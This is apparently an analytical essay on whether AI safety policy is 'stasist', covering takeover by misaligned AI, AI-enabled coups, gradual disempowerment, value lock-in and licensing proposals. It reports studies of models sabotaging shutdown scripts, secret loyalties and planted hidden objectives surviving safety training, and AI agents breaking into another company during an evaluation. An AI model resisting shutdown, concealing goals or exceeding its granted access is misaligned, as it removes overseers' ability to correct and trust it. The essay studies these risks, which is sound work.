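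Nielsen admits that monitoring has often helped to make dangerous things safer, and that it gives the people who do it power over everybody else. He is interested in technical designs that would limit this power. One would screen orders for synthetic DNA while they remain encrypted, and another would let inspectors confirm facts about a nuclear warhead without learning its design. He does not claim that anyone yet knows how to build a whole system of this kind. Still, these projects weaken the assumption that we must choose between Bostrom's tags and no monitoring.

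### When change outruns the rules

David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, answered Toner in a 2025 essay. He agrees that dynamism versus stasis is an important dimension of the dispute and that much of the AI safety movement has leaned towards stasis. But he thinks dynamism depends on predictability, and that very fast change can destroy it.

His argument comes from game theory. Cooperation can develop among self-interested people if they meet repeatedly under stable rules, because they learn what others will do and what happens if they cheat. They can cope with chance as long as they know the odds, as with dice. They do much worse when they don't know what the possible outcomes are worth, or even whether they are still playing the same game. A new technology can change the outcomes, and if another arrives before people have adjusted, they never have time to settle on anything.

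The fishers of Alanya needed more than ten years to settle on their rota. If new boats and fish-finding equipment had transformed the fishery every season, they would have learned from each year's catch about conditions that no longer existed. Change this fast threatens two of Postrel's five criteria. People cannot make enduring commitments if they have no idea what their promises will mean in two years, and they cannot work out nested rules for a practice that keeps disappearing.

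Manheim takes part of this from Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970). Toffler argued that accelerating change leaves people anxious and disoriented, and that a society has to manage the pace and kind of change or become unstable. When critics complained that planning imposes values on the future, he replied that failing to plan does too, often with worse results. Manheim suggests that the upheavals of the internet and social media arguably proved Toffler right, though about thirty years late. This is weak evidence, because people have complained of disorientation in most periods of rapid change, and a prediction without a date is hard to refute.

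Manheim also rejects the urn because it suggests that one person draws one ball at a time. In reality, many people move through a huge space of possible technologies at once, and each person's moves change the others' options. Most moves make little difference. Some open several very different paths. Machine vision, for example, makes mass surveillance possible but not inevitable. Some regions of the space, such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship, cannot be left once entered, so dynamism ends there.

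This picture is better than the urn because it allows people to change direction before they reach a dangerous region. It also includes permanent dictatorship among the places to avoid, which counts against Bostrom's remedy as well as reckless invention. But it gives no method for finding the edge of a dangerous region. Manheim half apologizes for offering another abstract thought experiment, since he knows Toner distrusts them.

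He would like people to build houses, energy supplies and transport faster, because their effects are fairly predictable, and he reserves extreme caution for a few fields such as engineered pathogens and smarter-than-human AI. He hopes for shared norms, rather than better planners, under which society decides collectively on the most radical technologies, so that the people most willing to take risks can't choose for everyone. He leaves open how this would work. If a single laboratory can ignore the norm, somebody will need the authority to enforce it, and he hoped to avoid relying on such authority.

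### What this leaves of dynamism

Manheim's argument limits where dynamism applies, but it does little to support planning. Toffler expected technocracy to fail because it was too slow, at a time when governments treated forecasts of one or two years as long-range planning. If a technology changes before a cooperative can learn to manage it, a ministry will probably be too late as well. So the argument supports slowing a particular kind of change, or leaving time between one large step and the next, though a pause helps only if people use it to learn. In the table, a society whose risk halved after every trial did far better than one whose risk halved after every twenty.

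Postrel's stable foundations are a partial answer, because people can adapt better to fast change when they know the most general rules will hold. Her answer fails if a technology damages those foundations, for instance by giving a small group enough power to ignore the courts.

Bostrom's types also threaten dynamism to very different degrees. The Montreal Protocol dealt with one type, many small harms that add up, by capping ozone-depleting chemicals while companies competed to replace them. A dangerous arms race calls for agreements between governments, which are hard to reach but do not require everyone to wear a camera. Controlling one scarce ingredient might be enough to contain even a weapon that a small group could build, as it has been so far for nuclear weapons. The nuclear case easily meets Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation, since governments know what uranium can do and which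 facilities to watch.

The argument would defeat dynamism rather than just limit it if an invention could destroy civilization, needed only common materials, gave no useful warning and left no time to build a defence. Decentralized experimentation would then eventually lead to ruin, because some experimenter would be careless or malicious. Nobody has shown that such an invention exists or ruled it out. A dynamist who relies on humanity's good record so far is making the same mistake as the 37 lucky societies.

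Central control also has difficulty with dangers that experts fail to foresee. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. As Nielsen recounts, it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would stay inert, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Surveillance of private citizens would not have prevented this, since the government was running the test. Eight years earlier, physicists had concluded that a thermonuclear explosion could not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They had to rely on theory because, if they were wrong, nobody would have been able to repeat a full test.

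## Could AI itself end an open-ended future?

The dangers in Bostrom's urn are mostly inventions that people might misuse. Advanced AI could also end open-ended change without any weapon, and in some scenarios without anyone intending harm. Toner therefore suggests thinking less about safety in general and more about threats to a dynamic future. Dynamists may have their own reasons to fear AI, because people who are dead or powerless can't benefit from an open future.

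There are four main fears. Misaligned systems could take over, a small group could use obedient systems to seize power, people could gradually lose their influence, or a regime could use AI to make its goals permanent. Each would damage a different part of dynamism first, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Takeover by misaligned systems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, gives the starkest version of the argument that AI could end an open-ended future. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones.

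The argument starts with AI companies wanting to sell systems that can finish long, complicated projects. To do that, a system must keep finding new routes when something blocks the old one. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behaviour and says it doesn't require humanlike desires. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plan as soon as an opponent interferes and keeps playing to win.

However, developers do not write goals into such systems. They adjust a network until its behaviour looks right, and it may end up pursuing something that merely coincided with good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed.

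An AI system with the wrong goal has reason to resist people who try to correct it or switch it off, and to acquire money, energy and computing power, which help with almost any goal. Resistance from a weak system is a nuisance, but a system far more capable than people would win, and humanity may die because the system has other uses for what people need to live.

Extinction would end every part of dynamism. But in this scenario feedback fails before anyone dies, because the AI system resists repairs once it can. Unlike the Comet's cabin, which could not deliberately hide its cracks from engineers, the system might also behave well in tests until it was able to resist repairs.

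MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whom MIRI quotes in support, has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable number to give governments, but has also said he thinks the risk is above 50%. Such wide disagreement among people who all take the danger seriously suggests that no data settle the matter.

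The Stockfish example supports less of the argument than MIRI needs. Stockfish represents only a chessboard, so it never resists when someone closes the program. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) provides some more direct evidence. It reports that some models working through maths problems sabotaged a script that would have shut them down, occasionally even after being told to allow the shutdown. This doesn't establish that the models had a lasting goal, since training that rewards finished tasks could produce the same behaviour. MIRI could fairly answer that such training is how a model would acquire a wrong goal.

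The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says a loss of control would require AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and deployment where they have the opportunity. It found early signs of the capabilities, though not at a sufficient level, and said experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. It came out in February, before that summer's incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organizations' computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still called current capabilities insufficient in August, but it cited the February report for this, so this is not a separate finding.

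### A coup that needs few people

Aligning AI with its users would not prevent a coup, and might make one easier. People who seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. An insider at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and armies might deploy them without knowing about it. Or a few executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and set huge numbers of copies to work on strategy,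 hacking and weapons before anyone else could respond.

Competition for power would end first, along with any criticism that threatened the ruler. Ordinary experiments might survive, but they would need the ruler's permission. He could let people open shops, invent things, and even grow rich.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the full sequence is conjecture. The secret loyalties are less speculative. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic planted hidden instructions in models and found that they survived later safety training. This seems to be better evidence about coups than about AI deceiving its evaluators, which is what MIRI cites it for, because people planted the instructions deliberately, as a plotter would. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues hid an objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and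 the one that failed had no access to the model's parameters or training data. Audits may therefore work quite well when auditors have that access, which a plotter would try to deny them.

A commenter on the coups report added that a person who seizes power with AI makes it much easier for misaligned systems to take that power from him, because he has to trust the systems with it and can't easily use people to keep them in check.

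### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people gradually lose power without anyone seizing it. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today largely because they cannot run without human participation. In the American economy, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and workers have received about 60 percent of output for over a century.

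Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. A company that insists on human workers and managers then loses to one that doesn't. Employment law and payroll taxes, which apply to people but not to AI, speed up the replacement of workers. Young people see less point in learning a trade, so employers have even more reason to automate it. As wages disappear, households have less to spend, and companies make less of what households want.

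Governments, similarly, have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have had to give them something in return. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines to police its streets, could be even less responsive.

The same might happen to culture. A harmful ideology has always needed living people to spread it, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues give only one real example, a small one. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody persona called Sydney, users posted the conversations online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's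 system.

People would presumably notice some of this and ask for help. But if the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, they will depend on a state that by then no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should pass taxes on AI use early, while they still have an incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, but the tax would also lead the state to rely on AI revenue.

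The same paper weakens its comparison with oil states by falsely claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. They are fairly comfortable but have little say in how their countries are run. This fits what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous while losing influence, rather than absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs. Norway is an exception, since it was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

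Human participation fails first on this route. Competition drives the whole process, which is awkward for Postrel. Each employer, customer and voter may choose freely, and the process needs no planner or tyrant.

AI might also displace people too fast for them to learn from the change. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which firms can employ humans, machines or both. In the model, firms that mix the two can reduce their human share gradually. But if some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can drive all the human-only firms out of business at once. Nobody knows which case real industries will resemble.

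Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the gradual story implausible for the opposite reason, that it contains only feedback that makes things worse. In it, workers don't strike, parties don't form, and nobody's attitudes change, although people have resisted and redirected technologies throughout history. He slightly overstates this, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would coordinate, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But they give resistance a small role, and he is right that this is an assumption. He also expects serious conflict before advanced AI arrives, as people react to the prospect of it. That would make a quiet decline less likely, though a government facing such conflict might well invoke emergency powers.

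So far the measurements concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used privacy-protecting software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could lead someone to believe falsehoods, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe problem, was possible in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people sending feedback may have changed.

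Users also rated these conversations higher than average. This matters to a dynamist because customers' approval is supposed to correct a product's mistakes, and companies train models partly on such ratings. Still, the study mostly measured what a conversation might lead to. Postrel would probably also ask who gets to decide that another adult's judgement isn't authentic. And a few people taking bad advice is very different from a society losing control of its government.

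Even heavy dependence on AI need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and never having a realistic way to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues give a plausible account of how people could lose influence, but they have much less evidence that nobody could reverse the loss.

### Would an economy run by AI count?

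In one possible future, AI companies go on inventing, criticizing one another's products and going bankrupt, while humans live on an allowance and decide nothing important. Toner says this would not be real dynamism, "even if there were a vibrant AI economy of invention and creation". She admits that Postrel doesn't write directly about human agency, but argues by analogy that Postrel shouldn't celebrate such a future, because she wouldn't celebrate one in which rich corporations created and competed while most people couldn't take part.

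Some accelerationists don't accept this condition. The founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, wrote in 2022 that they had no particular allegiance to biological forms of intelligence. They want intelligence to grow and spread, whether or not it is human. Toner agrees that dynamism without human agency leads to roughly that outcome, and calls it much easier to achieve and much less appealing.

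She compares it to Bostrom's image of a Disneyland with no children. But Bostrom was describing a society full of marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them. An accelerationist could reply that AI systems may turn out to be conscious, in which case there would be someone to enjoy the marvels.

Postrel's five criteria don't settle the dispute, since they refer to individuals and groups without specifying what kind of being counts. A better argument for Toner's condition is based on who judges the experiments. Customers decided which Californian doughnut shops succeeded, so the shops got better at making what people liked. If all the customers were AI systems, the shops would still improve, perhaps faster, but at serving AI systems. People would have no more reason to value this than to value the rapid evolution of a bacterium. The argument leaves open whether AI systems have interests that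 matter, but it explains why somebody who cares about people can't take a busy economy as proof that dynamism has survived.

Participation also comes in degrees. Kulveit and colleagues note that many Indigenous peoples in North America now make more elaborate traditional art than before and reach wider audiences, yet have little influence over the states they live in. Humans could be in a similar position, free to experiment within limits that others set.

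### Goals that never wear out

Tyrannies have so far been temporary, partly because tyrants die. Khrushchev changed course after Stalin's death, and Deng did after Mao's. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan treated succession as one weak point of such regimes. Another was that their leaders could see freer countries doing better.

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI with human-level abilities could remove the first weakness. A regime could preserve a detailed record of its goals, because computers copy data exactly and correct errors. It could then staff its institutions with AI systems that pursue those goals and do not age. Copies of these systems could check one another for drift and consult a stored original when a new situation made the goals unclear. Backups in many places would survive local disasters. Finnveden,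 Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions of years, and possibly much longer, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

People in such a society might still write novels and start businesses, but they couldn't test its fixed goals by experiment or change them through criticism. Postrel wants the outermost rules to be hard to change, like a building's foundations, whereas lock-in would make them impossible to change.

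Exact copying is ordinary engineering, but the rest of the argument assumes that the builders have solved alignment and that nothing unforeseen happens over a period far longer than recorded history. Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his case that this could be humanity's most important century, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". At the time, he had only some informal notes by Riedel to rely on, not a detailed technical report. The 2022 report is far more careful, but it is still an argument about what would be possible.

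One reason for doubt is Nielsen's view that a civilization has to solve alignment repeatedly, because even AI systems that replaced humanity would have to worry about their own successors. A locked-in regime could avoid this only through literal stasis, by refusing to build better systems and preventing everyone else from building them.

### Speculative harms and certain controls

A sceptic can find all four stories coherent and still object to acting on them, because the harms are speculative while controls impose burdens straight away. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, held a moderate version of this view in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He wanted the arguments to be analysed much more thoroughly before he would urge people doing other good work to switch to AI. He was talking about careers, but his standard seems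 at least as appropriate for laws, which also bind people who disagree.

Researchers have since observed a few of the steps separately, such as models resisting shutdown or keeping planted secrets. The whole sequence is less likely than any single step. If the three conditions for a loss of control were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all three holding would be one in eight, which would still be alarming for an irreversible outcome. The conditions are probably not independent, though, because companies give more access to more capable systems.

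The harm done by controls is also less certain than the sceptic suggests. Years after the GDPR took effect, economists still disagree about how many apps it destroyed. The harm also depends on the control. Requiring developers to let auditors search a model for hidden loyalties would do much less harm than banning them from training it, and legislators could repeal the requirement if the fear behind it proved groundless.

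### When the protection becomes permanent

Other controls would be harder to undo. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and a worldwide halt requires someone who can find and stop violators. Toner warns that avoiding catastrophe by massively concentrating power would not be success, because a good future also needs decentralized experiments afterwards. Nielsen likewise thinks surveillance that depends on trusted authorities is a recipe for authoritarianism.

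A temporary regime could become permanent without anyone planning it. Suppose governments create an agency to inspect computing centres and forbid certain research. Its staff owe their jobs to the danger. More seriously, if nothing goes wrong, the ban may have worked or the danger may never have been great, and the agency has forbidden the experiments that could show which. Because its authority is worldwide, no country has a different policy that would allow a comparison. This was one of Caplan's reasons for fearing world government more than AI or any other single technology. If there is too much for human inspectors to watch, the agency will want to use AI inspectors, which would never age or refuse an order.

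The historical evidence is mixed. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than four decades. But Britain did eventually end wartime food rationing, nine years after the war. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear material since the early 1960s without becoming a government. It mostly keeps track of a few scarce materials, has no army, and relies on its members for money. An agency seems less likely to take over when its powers are narrow and it cannot enforce them alone.

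People who make a rule permanent, even a good one such as Postrel's, also make permanent their own mistakes about how to apply it and whom it protects. The American Constitution, one of the more successful frameworks for an open society, barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Because that restriction had an end date, Congress was able to ban it from January 1, 1808.

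## Which AI safety proposals are stasist?

MIRI's worldwide halt is at one extreme of the proposals from people worried about AI. Most of the others are milder, and Toner tried to sort some of them in her May 2025 essay. She thinks some of the policies that AI safety advocates favour are stasist, and that the community as a whole "can have a stasist vibe", but she doesn't think AI safety is inherently stasist.

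She is an insider in this community and sat on OpenAI's board when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Some people still believe the firing was a plot by safety advocates. In a footnote, she repeats the board's explanation that Altman was not consistently candid.

### What the critics get wrong

Critics often call AI safety advocates anti-technology. Toner finds this completely at odds with the people she knows, who are early adopters and enthusiasts for the Industrial Revolution. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. These employees may be wrong about where AI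 is heading, but their work building it supports Toner's view.

Critics also often complain that AI safety belongs to a wider "safetyist" culture that wants to remove every risk, no matter what is sacrificed. Toner replies that the field has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation and whose members like bets with a small chance of a huge benefit. Liking such bets is consistent with worrying about AI, since someone can accept nine failed start-ups for the sake of one success and still refuse a gamble that would kill everyone if it failed.

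Toner thinks the critics are really objecting to control. Postrel complained that stasis "asks people with new ideas to justify them to boards and commissions". A person can love AI, take large risks and still want a board to decide who may build it. Postrel would call such a person a technocrat. Unfortunately, Toner uses only the broader term "stasist", which also covers Pat Buchanan, and the people she describes have very little in common with him.

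She offers no programme of her own, but finds several existing ideas that fit Postrel's five criteria. Transparency and protection for whistleblowers help people criticize AI companies and act on what they know. Outside auditors can make a company's promises credible. Open-weight models let many people experiment, though she would like some "precautionary friction" before anyone publishes a frontier model. She also likes the idea of speeding up defensive technologies, but can't easily connect it to any of the five criteria.

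### One project, or very few

Many people in AI safety have long assumed that it is better to have fewer leading AI projects, and perhaps best to have only one. If two companies get close to human-level AI and neither knows how to align it, they can agree to slow down more easily than ten could. A regulator would also have fewer companies to watch.

The main safety reason for limiting the number of teams is that a race gives everyone an incentive to skimp on precautions. Toner cites *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper that modelled such a race and concluded that having fewer teams helps. *Racing to the Precipice* concludes in the same sentence that reducing enmity between teams also helps, so even in this model safety can be improved without concentrating power.

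In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner said she saw the logic of having few projects but kept asking "Then what?", because a very small group would then hold an extremely powerful technology. She did not rule out concentration, but she wanted anyone who thinks it necessary to be alarmed by that conclusion, look for evidence that the tradeoff is worth it, and plan how to spread the power out again.

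Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that the choice depends heavily on how likely a loss of control is, and that well-informed people put it anywhere from 0.1 to 50 percent. Suppose a single project would halve this risk but add a 2 percent risk of lasting tyranny. Two people who want to avoid the same outcomes could still disagree about the project. Someone who starts at 50 percent would accept it because the total danger would fall to about 27 percent, while someone who starts at 0.1 percent would reject it because the total would rise to about 2 percent.

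Opinion had begun to shift by 2025. Toner credits Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with drawing the community's attention to concentrated power. The programmer Jeremy Howard, who also expects AI to become very powerful, thinks centralized power is more dangerous than misaligned superintelligence.

No single project had emerged by late 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower progress. This is mild evidence that four rivals are few enough to talk to one another, but much weaker evidence that they would keep an agreement, because endorsing an essay does not commit them to anything.

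### Keeping dangerous models from spreading

Nonproliferation aims to prevent terrorists and other malicious people from misusing AI. Its supporters expect AI to make it much easier to hack a power grid or create a new pathogen, and they point out that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner broadly accepts this but disagrees with the conclusion of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments must keep models with these capabilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely. As she describes their plan, governments would track advanced chips, companies would lock up the parameters of dangerous models, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse.

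Toner's main objection is that the plan aims at a fixed capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. Each new best model takes more computing power to build than the last, but the cost of matching its performance then falls quickly. AlexNet, an image-recognition system that was very hard to build in 2012, is very easy to build now. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

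She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a related point about the real nuclear controls. They were somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, but that limited enforcement still took a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

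This argument doesn't rule out controls on frontier AI. Limits on chip exports might well reduce the number of countries that can assemble hundreds of thousands of processors, even though they can't stop someone from assembling eight in a basement.

### Adaptation buffers

Some defenders of open models argue only that nonproliferation would be draconian and wouldn't work. Toner goes further because the threat from terrorists would remain. She wants societies to use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period between learning that a dangerous capability is coming and its becoming widely available.

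Suppose tests show that AI will soon be able to help a novice break into a water company's control system. The first model that can do it appears six months later, and anyone can download an equivalent eighteen months after that. This gives water companies two years to prepare. Toner suggests that a government could use that time to teach operators about the threat and help them rework their security, while software firms build the newest models into defensive tools. Officials could also plan how the economy would recover if a big attack succeeded. Against engineered diseases, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work on many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and watching for outbreaks. She warns that she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

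Better forecasting lengthens the buffer by starting it earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon. Delaying the spread of the model also lengthens it, and Toner is glad that developers usually keep frontier models private until open equivalents appear months or years later.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread. It notes that restricting a model also blocks its good uses and gets harder as more developers appear. It presents adaptation as a complement to such restrictions.

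Adaptation suits a dynamist because thousands of people and organizations, including local governments, hospitals and start-ups, can work on it separately, and one group's failure needn't ruin the others' work. It still involves some compulsion, since DNA screening may well need a law. But that law would apply to a few suppliers of a dangerous material and wouldn't restrict everyone else's computers.

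Wiblin objected that some adaptations may be too hard. If an amateur could start a pandemic, preventing the attack might be far easier than coping with it. Toner answered that nonproliferation would fail anyway, however attractive it is. She also thinks people exaggerate how certain disaster is, because police watch terrorist groups and because, as far as she knows, many simple attacks that people have described for years have never happened.

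Toner's answer is convincing against permanent restriction but less so against delay. If a vaccine programme needs five years and the buffer lasts two, another year of secrecy could matter a lot. She accepts this kind of delay, and has found that many supposed advocates of nonproliferation want only that. They expect AI to advance so fast that the restrictions would be brief. They often worry more about AI takeover than about terrorists, but think terrorism sounds like a more respectable concern. So the dispute is partly about how long the restrictions should last. Her buffers don't address takeover, and she is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

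That may already be happening. In the spring of 2025 she thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If capabilities spread within a couple of years, as she expects, most of the buffer had passed by the end of 2026.

The Sanders and Casar bill in Congress includes nonproliferation. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and publishing an open-weight model would presumably count as distribution. The proposed secretary for AI would adjust the amount of computing power that makes a model "advanced" each year. If that threshold rises as frontier models use more computing power, the rule will still apply to a few large companies, but if it doesn't change while computing gets cheaper, more and more people will need permission, which is the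 outcome Toner warned about.

### A licence to train

A licence requires a developer to get permission in advance, rather than punishing it after harm occurs as a fine does. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described in *Frontier AI Regulation* how licences could work at two stages. Before releasing a frontier model widely, a company would have to show that it had met safety standards, much as a drug maker does. Before training one, it might have to show that it could protect the model from theft and had assessed the risks. They wanted oversight to start before training because someone could steal a model before its release, or a company might use a powerful model internally without ever releasing it.

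AI models can be dangerous before they are released. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. The break-in happened during what METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, described as a cybersecurity evaluation. A licence that covered only the release of models would not have applied.

The case for requiring permission in advance is strongest where nobody could pay for the damage. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that for a catastrophe "the only instrument that works is regulation before the fact". A dynamist can't easily dismiss this argument, because Postrel herself rules out sheltered experiments.

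Licensing had influential supporters in 2023. *Certified Safe* (2024) lists Altman, who testified to the Senate in favour of it, Jason Matheny, head of the RAND research institute, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Toner recalls that AI policy people who worried about human extinction treated it as their standard recommendation for months. Anderljung and colleagues had been more cautious, offering licensing as one option among several. They considered it justified only for the riskiest activities and thought it could be excessive for the systems of the time.

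They also anticipated much of the dynamist criticism, warning that rules made too early could entrench mistaken ideas, that companies could capture a regulator that knows less than they do, and that the paperwork would favour established firms. They proposed frequent updates to the rules and subsidies for small developers. These would help, but an applicant would still have to satisfy officials who may not know what a safe system looks like. Officials can also be certain and wrong, as New York's cosmetology board was about what to require of Vidal Sassoon.

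The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes a good reply to supporters of regulating models, which is that placing the burden of compliance on a few developers leaves millions of users free to apply the technology as they like. Rules on each use of AI can be at least as onerous as rules on models. So licensing may restrict experiments in building frontier models while protecting the far more numerous experiments in using them. How worthwhile this tradeoff is depends on how many people would otherwise build or modify the models.

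In the summer of 2023 Toner helped run two workshops on how a licensing regime might work. She has since written that the workshops found licensing wasn't feasible, "at least at that time", which didn't surprise her. Toner and Fist explained in 2023 that developers had no mature methods of managing risk for officials to require, and that government agencies lacked expertise. A heavy burden would also encourage evasion. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments into smaller ones, and developers might likewise count computing power in ways that keep them under a threshold. Toner and Fist preferred a register of large models, with reports to the government on their training and testing, which could help officials build the knowledge they lacked.

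Most of these reasons could disappear as testing improves and agencies hire experts. Postrel's objection would remain, because it concerns what any board can know about things nobody has tried. American law may also be an obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the Constitution significantly constrains licensing, partly because the First Amendment may give models' algorithms or outputs some protection. Scher works at MIRI, which favors strict limits on AI, so this view is unlikely to come from opposition to regulation.

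Toner called the push for licensing "short-lived" in 2025, but it has come back. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would license the organizations that assess AI developers, not the developers themselves. WLRN reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A power to stop a project is less stasist than a license because the developer can go ahead unless officials find a reason to object, though they might find it too late.

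The Sanders and Casar bill goes much further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. Taken literally, this would stop a small company from adapting a large open-weight model. A government could also prolong the pause by leaving some of the department's posts empty. After the pause, companies would need federal approval to deploy new systems.

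None of these bills had become law by early December. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before release, but the Sanders bill was gaining support as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January.

### Planning backwards from victory

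In some AI safety circles, people ask one another for their "theory of victory", a description of a world that has dealt safely with advanced AI. Planners can work backwards from it to what must happen first. Without one, people may do many useful things but miss the step that all the others depend on, which is a serious worry if a single failure could be final.

Toner accepts working backwards as a way to think about strategy, but she objects to fixing on one destination. Nearly all the theories of victory she has heard involve a single project building human-level AI, whether an international one, an American one or "the good AGI lab", and they put off the question of what happens after that. Few proposals match Clinton and Gore's bridge to the twenty-first century more closely.

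Toner rejects the aim of this proposal, whereas she mostly shares the aims of the others and dislikes their means. She doesn't believe there is an optimal endpoint, and hopes only that people will get through an acute period of risk into a world that can keep changing. She told 80,000 Hours that governments should prepare many possible responses and learn enough about AI to know which ones they need. She gave nuclear weapons as an example of muddling through competently, citing a major treaty and a huge monitoring system.

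Wiblin replied that people who want a complete solution do so because they think a loss of control is overwhelmingly likely and the technical problems are extremely hard, not simply because they have tidy minds. If they are right, half-measures will fail however many there are. He also thought more people had come to accept half-measures in recent years.

By late 2026 the AI companies themselves favoured going step by step. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts the senator's permanent ban with OpenAI's idea of raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve. The ban rules out one future but doesn't choose among the rest, so it isn't quite a theory of victory.

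### Closing the gates

Anthony Aguirre makes a case for strict control that a dynamist should find harder to dismiss. He is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he proposes to "close the Gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. He would enforce this by capping computing power. But he also wants people to build "many other forms of AI", which he calls Tool AI. A system with one or two of the three properties could qualify, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He doesn't claim that these tools are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

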